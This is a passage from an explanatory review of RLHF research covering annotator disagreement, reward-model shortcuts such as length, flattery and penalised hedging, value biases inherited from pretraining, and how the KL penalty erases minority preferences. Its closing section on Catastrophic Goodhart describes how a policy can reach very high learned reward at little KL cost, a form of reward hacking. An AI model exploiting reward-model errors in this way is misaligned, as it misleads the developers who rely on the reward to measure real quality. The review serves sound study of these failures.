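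The disagreement in the experiment also had an unusually clear source, two sets of instructions. Zhang and colleagues' similar model had modest results, which suggests that disagreement between people is harder to detect. The method predicts a separate range for each answer, so it can't show whether the people who dislike one answer are the ones who like another. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the predicted ranges will match the real ones.

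### Comparing answers without scores

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. Because it doesn't have to reduce those shares to one score per answer, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. With enough data and a good enough model, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs the developer chose. Training then looks for a policy whose answers beat those of any other policy at least half the time, which in game theory is a Nash equilibrium.

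Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one answer in one pair and has no preference in the other pairs, and together their preferences form a cycle. RLHF without a penalty always gives one answer if a certain type is very slightly rarer than the other two, and always gives another if that type is very slightly more common. Nash learning gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, and the proportions shift smoothly as the population changes.

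The extra variety doesn't quite serve everyone. The policy picks among the three answers at random, whatever type of person is asking, so people often get an answer that suits somebody else. When there are only two answers, Nash learning gives the majority's choice. In the example with A and B at κ = 30, it would pick A, as RLHF does.

The Nash method also takes more work, because at each training step the policy writes an answer, a second policy writes a competing one, and the preference model compares them. In the version that worked best, the second policy is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. On a summarisation task, a large Google model acting as judge preferred this version to an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, though Nash versions with other settings lost to the baseline. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that either method is better,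 since the two relied on different learned models of preference.

### Serving groups separately

If a single policy can't suit everyone, a developer can sort annotators into clusters, learn a reward for each, and train the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster, an approach Gölz and colleagues trace to two 2024 papers. The sorting needs linked comparisons or other information about annotators, for the reasons above. The objective can also make one group much worse off for a small gain to another. In the example with A and B, always giving B provides the majority with a value of 0.5 and the minority with 1. The policy that does best for the worst-off group gives B only 55% of the time, which leaves both groups at about 0.55.

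A better option is to give different people different answers. If the developer knows who belongs to which group, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average value of 0.76, which is higher than any single answer can achieve.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that does this for groups that overlap. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would quickly become impossible, because 20 groups can combine in about a million ways. Their method keeps one policy per group, blends the policies of all the groups a person belongs to, and updates each of those policies after that person's comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee of about κ/2, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

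On the coffee ratings, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 for the new method, 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random, with no training. So Nash learning raised satisfaction across the population but left its worst-served group further from what was possible than random choice did. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice.

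Both tests involved a handful of fixed options, and nobody has shown that the guarantee carries over to a language model that can write anything. Halving the size of the smallest group also doubles the number of comparisons required. The developer must know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and when the person uses the model, which means collecting personal information or inferring it from conversations. The developer must also name the groups in advance. The three annotators who wanted warnings about headache pills may not share an age, gender or job, in which case none of the groups a developer is likely to name would protect them.

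## What does a reward model learn besides the annotators' preferences?

Even if all annotators wanted the same thing, a reward model could learn something else from their labels. A preference label shows only which answer someone chose, so the model can learn to reward any feature that often appears in chosen answers, whether or not annotators cared about it. Developers also build the reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and the labels change only some of what that model learned.

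### How a coincidence becomes a reward

Imagine annotators who care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer nine times out of ten. In 80% of their pairs, the more accurate answer is also the longer one. The longer answer therefore wins 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A network can detect length much more easily than accuracy, and if it relies on length alone, the best-fitting bonus for the longer answer is

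ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05

Length earns this bonus although no annotator wanted long answers. If the network could recognise accuracy perfectly, length would earn nothing.

Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Testing the reward model on new pairs from the same source won't expose it, because longer answers tend to be more accurate in those pairs too. This reward model would predict 74% of choices, slightly more than InstructGPT's did. It goes wrong when the longer answer isn't the more accurate one. Seven of ten annotators chose the brief headache answer, but their labels are only a few among thousands, and the bonus for length could still give the cautious answer a higher score.

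In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure with simulated robots whose true reward they knew. One robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the example movements approached from the front, so moving the spoon further towards the patient was almost always an improvement. The learned reward identified the better of two new attempts 97.6% of the time, but it also rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In another task, the robot did much better once the researchers removed irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, from the reward model's input. Developers can't similarly remove length or tone from the text they show a reward model.

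### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may have learned a shortcut, or people may actually like long answers. Researchers can test this by changing only the length and asking people to judge the result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any other changes that rewriting tends to cause should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

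On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Noise in the votes probably explains some of this conflict. If every pair split people 84 to 16, in line with the agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators, a fourth person would disagree with the majority vote of the other three about 21% of the time. People may well be more evenly split when two answers differ only in style.

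The average also hides large differences between the features. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they scored the version with the list higher 89.5% of the time but conflicted with people on only about 13% of pairs, because people usually chose the list too. That reward looks much like a preference the annotators really had. Flattery is harder to interpret. The reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so they conflicted with people on 40.6% of them.

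Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these rewards in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Taken alone, these rates would justify bonuses of 0.64 for a list and 0.18 for jargon. The bonus for jargon is small, and jargon in ordinary answers may come with real expertise, which is a good reason to choose them. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon brought no extra expertise, and people liked it less. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

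### What else is in the data

Testing five chosen features can't reveal any others that matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without choosing features in advance. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small network then learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 features, and a language model named the features. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

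| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
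| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn about people's choices. The features are only correlated with those choices, which doesn't prove that annotators cared about the features themselves, but a reward model can learn the correlation whether or not they did.

The figure for sustainability reflects answers that mentioned it where it wasn't relevant, so people sensibly chose something else. They are unlikely to have objected to the environment as a subject, since three-quarters of the annotators behind Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn from their choices to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF's annotators tended to choose direct advice over clarifying questions. In the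 headache case, a reward model could therefore penalise an assistant for asking what the person has already taken, even though that may be the safest reply.

Some of the correlations reflect what people really chose, but developers may still want to remove them. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues overruled the voters in 1,000 of the clearest cases by reversing the labels. A reward model trained on the altered data chose the right answer to 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data. Guessing would score 25%. The change didn't harm performance on other questions.

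A reward for lists can also match the average preference while being wrong for many individuals. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, more than any other feature. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs.

### Pairs scored against their own labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a reward model contradicts the labels it learned from. The researchers used two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The model has 435 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. One version was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. The researchers used both versions to score all 160,800 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF and checked which answer in each pair scored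 higher.

| First version | After training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | AI labeler sided with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the annotator | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

After training, the reward model still scored 26% of the pairs against the annotator's choice. In 8% of all pairs, the model had agreed with the annotator before training and disagreed afterward. These reversals aren't surprising, because one network has to fit every label, and a change that improves the scores for one pair can reverse the order in another. The two scores in most pairs were nearly equal, so a small change was often enough. Training brought far more pairs into agreement with the annotators than it took out of agreement.

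The AI labeler, GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each answer was helpful and harmless. It found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs, so the last column can only describe the remaining 27%. Where the reward model disagreed with the annotator both before and after training, the labeler agreed with the annotator only 34% of the time. Some of the annotators' labels in these pairs are probably mistakes, or near-random choices between very similar answers, since even Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. But an AI labeler and a reward model may also rely on the same shortcuts, and Revel and colleagues suspect that the two had learned similar ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their agreement justifies rechecking the annotators' labels by hand, but not discarding them.

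The same study offers some evidence in favour of human labels. Before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, it scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one when the other features the study measured were equal. Afterwards it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher, so the labels had taught it to favour harmless answers, as the annotators were supposed to. Training also reduced the bonus for eloquence, a stylistic reward the model had learned earlier, from 1.40 to 0.81.

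### Removing a shortcut without adding another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted rewards with extra training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, added it to the rejected answer, and labelled the new version as rejected too. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not overrewarded either feature, so training them to penalise both moved them further from human preferences.

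Developers have made the same mistake with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 rankings. For each of a set of school maths problems, they wrote a wrong solution, a correct solution of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct one that was nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but usually scored the correct one higher when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to score the correct solution above the wrong one when it was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the reward for length, and had apparently created a reward for brevity.

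All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer, its score usually fell, even though the warning makes the answer less misleading. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's annotators to reward epistemic humility, so a developer who gives the same instruction today may be working against a bias already in the reward model.

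Some of these biases are easy to remove after training. Fein and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed on average, and subtracted the component along that direction before the network computed its score. The method reduced the penalty for hedging and the errors related to length, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for flattery, or for the tendency to reward text that resembles the writing of particular language models. These biases seem to involve many features at once, rather than a single direction that can be subtracted.

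*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several related shortcuts, removing one can make training exploit the others more. After a correction for length, the most likely replacements are flattery and a confident tone. The paper also cites a study in which two methods of removing the reward for length more than doubled errors on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. Someone who asks which painkillers are safe to combine may need a long answer, and a blanket correction can't distinguish that answer from padding.

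Benchmarks don't always reveal these problems, because they can contain shortcuts of their own. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features that separate chosen from rejected answers. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, so a reward model could do well on many of those questions by recognising an apology, without assessing whether the request was dangerous.

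### The model underneath

A reward model can't learn from labels how annotators judge a difference that never appears between the answers they compare. Movva and colleagues found that datasets vary greatly in which differences they contain. Annotators had the same instructions for PRISM and Community Alignment, but the answers they compared differed in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values, and differed more in content. A reward model trained on PRISM will still score two answers that differ in ways its labels barely cover, and those scores must depend largely on something other than the labels.

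Much of what a reward model knows besides the annotators' preferences comes from the language model it was built from. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train the result on preference labels. The reward model therefore starts with everything the network had already learned about language.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the pretrained model it is built on. They used questions with very short answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words, researchers can score every token as an answer and find the highest and lowest with certainty. In an earlier study, some of the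 same researchers had used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. This time they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary separates words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), from words about communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends").

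Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which suggests that neither family was simply giving certain words higher scores whatever the question. That does seem to have happened with the second dictionary, which covers moral themes. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as answers to both questions, which is hard to interpret as a view about authority.

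Llama-based models favoured agency more than Gemma-based models did, but the difference was moderate, and Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their top tokens. When the researchers searched the whole vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Three of the four Gemma-based models were also much larger than any of the Llama-based ones, so this comparison can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of size.

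### Tracing the difference back

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They took a small model from each family and checked how likely it was to give each word as its answer. The agency and communion difference appeared both in the versions that companies had tuned to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text, so it existed before anyone collected preference labels for these models.

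They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward, much as DPO does. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the score is

½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

A high score means Llama is more likely to give that answer. The first factor keeps the scores of tokens that neither model would ever use near zero. For example, a token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of practically zero. For the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The gap generally grew with the size of the models, so size alone doesn't explain the earlier result.

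### Can enough labels remove it?

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same roughly 77,000 Skywork preferences and the same settings for both. They checked the models' scores after every 1,000 training steps. The gap in how the two ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but then it stopped narrowing and never closed.

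The researchers also trained reward models on datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences. More data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close it. The source of the preferences mattered little. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two did not close even with the largest dataset. The researchers also found a large gap between another team's Gemma and Llama reward models, which had been trained on more than 630,000 preferences. However, that team's training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its other tendencies too.

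Even 100,000 labels may not always be enough. The experiments covered two kinds of values and small models. The training method adjusted only a small set of added weights, which might leave more of the original model intact than full training would. HH-RLHF has more than 100,000 labels, but a dataset's size matters less if few of its pairs involve the values in question. For example, almost none of InstructGPT's training prompts asked for a moral judgment.

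Evidence from one-word answers is limited because people rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever, and because the two families split some words into tokens differently, which makes them harder to compare. The earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers, but only in unusual strings that a search algorithm had built to score highly. Movva and colleagues consider it unclear how far such results apply to realistic prompts. The results are not enough to conclude that a Llama-based reward model prefers the brief headache answer because it leaves the decision to the user.

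The experiment shows that the labels alone didn't determine the scores, since two reward models learned different rankings from the same labels. The two models can't both match the annotators, but the study didn't ask people which word they would choose, so we don't know which model is closer. The annotators might have chosen "Love", "Freedom" or something else.

### The same pattern in trained models

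Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar effect in trained policies. They used a situation in which honesty and kindness conflict. Someone who baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is told how many stars out of five the expert would privately give the cake, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to three aims: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a particular way.

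Researchers trained models using every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (HH-RLHF and the AI-generated UltraFeedback) and two methods (DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF gave more weight to the listener's feelings, while those trained on UltraFeedback gave more to conveying the truth. But with either dataset, Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge.

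The exception was reinforcement learning, where all four combinations of model and dataset reached a similar balance between appearing informative and appearing kind. This may be because all four used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which had trained on parts of both datasets. ArmoRM is built on Llama and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, so these runs can't cleanly separate the influence of the labels from that of the base model. The starting models had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so some of their initial tendencies came from that tuning. Each run went through the preference data only once, and longer training might have brought the models closer together.

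The training method affects how much of a starting tendency survives. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of a Llama model on mixes of survey answers ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again on a balanced set. Training them to imitate example answers brought all eleven close to an even balance. DPO left them near where they had started, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle.

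The DPO result follows from its formula, which measures reward by how far the policy has moved from its reference model. When the labels are evenly split, the two answers should get equal reward, so the policy should keep the ratio it started with. A model that gives one side's answer nine times as often as the other's will therefore continue to do so. Liu and colleagues created these leanings through fine-tuning, so their experiment shows that such a leaning can persist, but not that pretraining creates one.

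### Is the pretraining text human judgment too?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they far outnumber the annotators any developer could hire. One could therefore say that human judgment still determines the score, but through books and websites as well as labels. The labels would be of little use without what the network learned from that text. Ten votes on a headache question can influence the score of an answer about cough medicine only because the network has already learned that both concern drugs, doses and risks. A network trained only on labels would need far more than 100,000 of them to learn what an overdose is.

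Writing a text that ends up in pretraining data is different from judging an assistant's answer. Someone who posted on a medical forum did not decide how cautious a chatbot should be. Pretraining text also contains the falsehoods and abuse that RLHF is meant to correct, so developers can't treat everything in it as a judgment worth keeping.

The difference between Gemma and Llama is especially hard to defend as a reflection of what people in general value. Both families learned from human writing but ranked "Love" and "Freedom" differently, so the cause must lie in how Google and Meta selected their text or trained their models. Revel and colleagues could not test whether pretraining data explained their reward model's disagreements with annotators, because they could not examine that data. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma because it runs faster also picks a set of values, probably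 without knowing what they are.

Whether a tendency inherited from pretraining is a problem depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. If they extend the designers' judgment, the tendency is harmless when the designers agree with it and an error when they don't. If their labels are evidence of a community's views, the pretraining text might add evidence, but it comes from an unknown sample that gives the most weight to whoever wrote the most. If the annotators have authority, the inherited tendency doesn't share it, because nobody asked the people who wrote the pretraining text to decide anything or agreed to follow them.

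Developers could test whether annotators would accept a value that the reward model inherited from its pretraining text. They could write two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they stress a person's own goals or their relationships, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, and compare annotators' choices with the reward model's scores. In the headache case, one version might stress that the reader knows their own body, and the other might suggest asking a relative to keep an eye on them. If annotators have no preference but the reward model consistently scores one version higher, the extra reward came from something other than their judgment. If most annotators choose the version it scores higher, their preference matches the inherited value, and the developer has less reason to remove that value.

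## What does the penalty for leaving the reference model add?

Even if the reward model had learned only the annotators' preferences, the trained model's output would depend partly on what the reference model tends to write, because of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The KL coefficient β determines how strong this influence is.

### The exact solution

Policy training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, an objective that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to research on optimal control from the 2000s. Rafailov and colleagues used its exact solution to derive DPO, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof. For a single prompt it goes like this:

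1. The objective is the average, over the policy's answers y, of r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).
2. Dividing by β doesn't change which policy is best. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then gives the average of ln(π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) − ln π(y).
3. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper probability distribution, π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
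4. The objective is now ln Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

In other words, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two answers the rescaling cancels out:

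π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes this as a logarithmic opinion pool, which merges distributions by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power that acts as its weight. The pool combines the reference model's distribution, which always has a weight of 1, with the distribution that the reward scores imply, which has a weight of 1/β. In the headache example, the reward scores imply 70% for the brief answer and 30% for the cautious one.

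The ten annotators' labels gave the brief answer a reward lead of ln(7/3), which multiplies its odds by 7/3 when β = 1 and by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784, when β = 0.1.

| Reference model's share for the brief answer | Policy's share with β = 1 | Policy's share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 37% | 99.92% |
| 80% | 90% | 99.99% |

With β = 1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the policy reproduces the annotators' vote. If the reference model favours the cautious answer 80 to 20, the policy gives the brief answer only 37% of the time. The annotators' majority then loses, even though every label reached the dataset and the reward model fitted them perfectly. If the reference model favours the brief answer 80 to 20, the policy gives it 90% of the time, a higher share than in either the reference model or the annotators' vote. The policy's share needn't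 fall between those two because their weights add up to more than 1.

With β = 0.1, the reference model and the three annotators who chose the cautious answer have little effect in this example. No intermediate value of β solves the problem for every prompt. For example, a β of about 0.38 would produce 70% where the reference model starts at 20%, but about 90% where it starts at 50%.

Lowering β also has no effect when the annotators are evenly split, since the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers, as it does under DPO. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) proposes raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model favours one answer 80 to 20 and β = 0.1, raising the other's reward by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, would make the two equally likely.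 In the paper's tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, the change made outputs more varied without lowering quality. The designer still has to decide which answers are good enough to get the increase.

### How the minority disappears

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. A low β is one cause, and low values are common. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and annotators split 51 to 49, a policy trained with β = 0.01 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

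Better labels or a better reward model wouldn't prevent this. Earlier research attributed lopsided models to reward models that overfit their data or had to combine many people's views into one score. The headache calculation has neither problem. The score gap is exactly the log odds of the vote, but the minority still disappears because training increases reward as far as the penalty allows. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove the bias.

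A reference model that almost never gives one of the answers can also cause collapse. To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues compared the probabilities of two generated answers to each prompt. The reference model often made one answer overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Some of this imbalance probably reflects length rather than opinion, as they acknowledge. An answer with 100 extra tokens, each with a probability of 80%, is about five billion times less likely than the same answer without them. But there are far more ways to word a long answer, so a model can give each long, cautious answer a tiny probability and still answer cautiously most of the time.

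Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward causes the loss, and that the penalty only counteracts it. The headache example supports this, since a policy with no penalty would give the brief answer every time. The penalty doesn't restore the annotators' 70–30 split, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model's distribution of answers.

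The paper's solution is to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward. This doesn't suit ordinary preference labels, which determine only the gaps between scores. With scores of 0.85 and 0, the model would always give the brief answer. With scores of 5.85 and 5, which fit the labels equally well, it would give that answer 54% of the time.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the solution is

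π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers)

The reference model no longer affects the result, and the policy in the headache example gives the brief answer exactly 70% of the time. They call this preference matching and prove that no other penalty or bonus achieves it, apart from variants that add terms that don't affect the solution.

The plain version failed in practice. The small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. One output from a Llama 2 model degenerated into the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, nearly all meaningless. Even if each has a low reward, together they can outweigh the sensible answers.

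Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the entropy bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They measured how much the policy's preferences between pairs of answers differed from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Model | β | Mismatch under standard RLHF | Lowest mismatch with the remedy | Reduction |
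|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The remedy reduced the mismatch in every case. The paper describes the reductions for Llama at β = 1 and OPT at β = 0.1 as better alignment with human preferences, which overstates them because the comparison is with a reward model, not with people. The researchers divided the rewards by β before calculating the target, so at β = 0.1 a policy that matched the headache annotators perfectly would give the brief answer 99.98% of the time. At β = 1, the Llama model's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the remedy was meant to increase variety.

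Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control its influence separately. A KL penalty does two things at once: it rewards varied answers and it discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method gives variety its own weight, α, and leaves β to control the pull of the reference model:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy stays close to the vote across three different reference models. It gives the brief headache answer 70% of the time if the reference model gives it 50% of the time, 67% if the reference rate is 20%, and 73% if the reference rate is 80%.

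The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with a DPO version of this method. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities and soon produces nonsense. The new method balanced quality and variety better than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of measures they tried. But quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from values below the one at which the policy matches the annotators' vote. The researchers suspect that noisy labels are the cause, since a policy that reproduces annotators' preferences also reproduces their mistakes.

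### When should a model match the vote?

Suppose seven annotators choose an answer with the correct dose of a painkiller and three choose one with the wrong dose. A policy that matched their votes would give the wrong dose 30% of the time. Standard RLHF with β = 0.1 and an even reference model would almost always give the correct one, so sharpening the majority helps here, as a majority vote among independent annotators would. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. The developer would then need to sort prompts by type, and the headache question could go in either group because it involves both medical facts and taste.

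Even on a matter of taste, matching the split in users' preferences satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of users prefer the brief answer and 30% the cautious one. If the policy picks at random in the same proportions, without knowing who is asking, the chance that a user gets the preferred answer is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Always giving the brief answer satisfies 70%. Matching does spread the disappointment more evenly, since users in the minority get their preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never.

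Variety is more useful when someone sees several answers, such as a writer who asks for ten story ideas and wants more than versions of the most popular one. Slocum and colleagues' method solved 10% more hard school maths problems than standard DPO when each model had 128 attempts, because its attempts differed more. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

Slocum and colleagues' political example is a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest favour three other policies. They would ideally like a model's answers to reflect that range. A model that gives each person one policy at random reflects it across the population, but each person still hears only one view. An answer that describes all four policies would be more informative, and the reward model can learn to favour such an answer if annotators see and choose it.

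### Does the penalty protect against a wrong reward?

Developers accept the reference model's influence partly because the penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar answers, which the reward model scores less reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this protection works. It defines the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error.

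The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

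Suppose a policy copies the reference model, except that in a fraction 10/t of cases it gives an answer with a reward above a large number t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL penalty depends on how rare such answers are under the reference model.

| t | Share of answers that change | KL cost if rewards above t had probability 1/t² (heavy-tailed) | KL cost if they had probability e^(−t) (light-tailed) |
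|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

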